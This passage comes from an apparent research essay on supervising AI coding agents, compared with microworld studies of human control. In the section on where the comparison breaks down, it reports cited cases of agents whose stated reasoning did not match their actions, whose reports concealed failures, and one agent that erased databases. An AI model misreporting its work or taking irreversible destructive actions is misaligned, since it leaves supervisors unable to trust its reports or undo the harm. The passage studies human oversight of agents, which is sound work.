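The experiments also show that late effects make systems harder to control and learn from. The same plausibly applies to agents whose mistakes surface late. Suppose an agent makes ten changes to a program every day, one change in 50 contains a fault, and each fault takes 30 days to cause trouble. After 30 days, the developer has seen no failures, but the program contains about six faults. A month without failures might also make the developer careless, but this is speculative. In AutoCAMS, students who had received 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one no more often than students who had received five.

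Simple models can survive contrary evidence, as the interviews with medical students showed. A developer who believes that passing tests proves code correct could treat each failure as an unlucky exception, much as the students patched their theory of heart failure. This is speculative, because the interviews with developers recorded their shortcuts at one time and did not follow what happened after a shortcut failed. In AutoCAMS, a single failure lastingly changed how people checked the automation. The evidence against the students' theory was a sentence in a textbook, which is easier to overlook than a program that crashes.

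When a developer updates an agent's model, a supervisor's experience with that agent may become out of date. Microworld researchers have shown that what people learn on one system often fails to carry over to another with a different structure. Changing a system while people were using it also disrupted some participants but not others. An update will therefore plausibly make some of a supervisor's experience misleading, but any estimate of how much would be speculative.

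An agent that stores memories can also change from one week to the next without an update, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review of 240 documented testing practices. They therefore recommend giving test results an expiry date. They also argue that agents' opacity, adaptation and delegation of tasks to one another weaken the operator's understanding of the system, but they leave the assessment of this problem to studies of human operators.

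### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the simulated sugar factory, an AI agent can describe its plan, its reasons and what it has done, which might spare its supervisor much of the inference that makes microworlds hard. But the description may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. The supervisor therefore has to decide whether to believe a report as well as work out what it means, whereas the readings in most microworlds were accurate and participants had only to interpret them.

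AutoCAMS comes closest to the situation of supervising an agent, because its aid stated a diagnosis in words and the student could check it against a fixed set of readings for each fault. An agent's supervisor may not know what to check, and a fluent explanation could either direct them to the right evidence or persuade them not to look. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some supervisors the agent's account, some a plain log of its actions and some both, with a planted error that the account leaves out.

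Supervisors of agents also have options that a fire chief or a reindeer owner lacks. They can often stop an agent, run it on a copy of the program, compare several attempts or restore an earlier version. Because supervisors who can undo a mistake don't need to foresee it, microworld results may make supervision look harder than it is. This advantage disappears when an action is irreversible. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent that erased databases. The advantage also shrinks when a fault is discovered after other work has come to depend on the faulty work. Tests on a copy cover only the situations someone thought of, and Richard and colleagues argue that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use less well for agents than for older kinds of system.

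The largest difference is that a few equations cannot describe an agent. The sugar factory follows one rule, so a researcher can say exactly what a good manager would do in any situation. Nobody can write such a rule for an agent that accepts any request in ordinary language and works on millions of different programs. A trainer therefore cannot give supervisors a correct diagram of the agent like the one Goode and Beckmann gave for their system, and a researcher cannot compute how well a perfect supervisor would do.

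If people struggle with a microworld governed by one equation, they will probably also struggle with a system that nobody can write down. But that equation was hard partly because it describes a factory unlike any that people know. Developers who review code are working in a familiar field, and can judge a change on its merits without understanding the agent that wrote it. Their ability to do so depends on keeping up their own programming skill, which is the problem Bainbridge raised.
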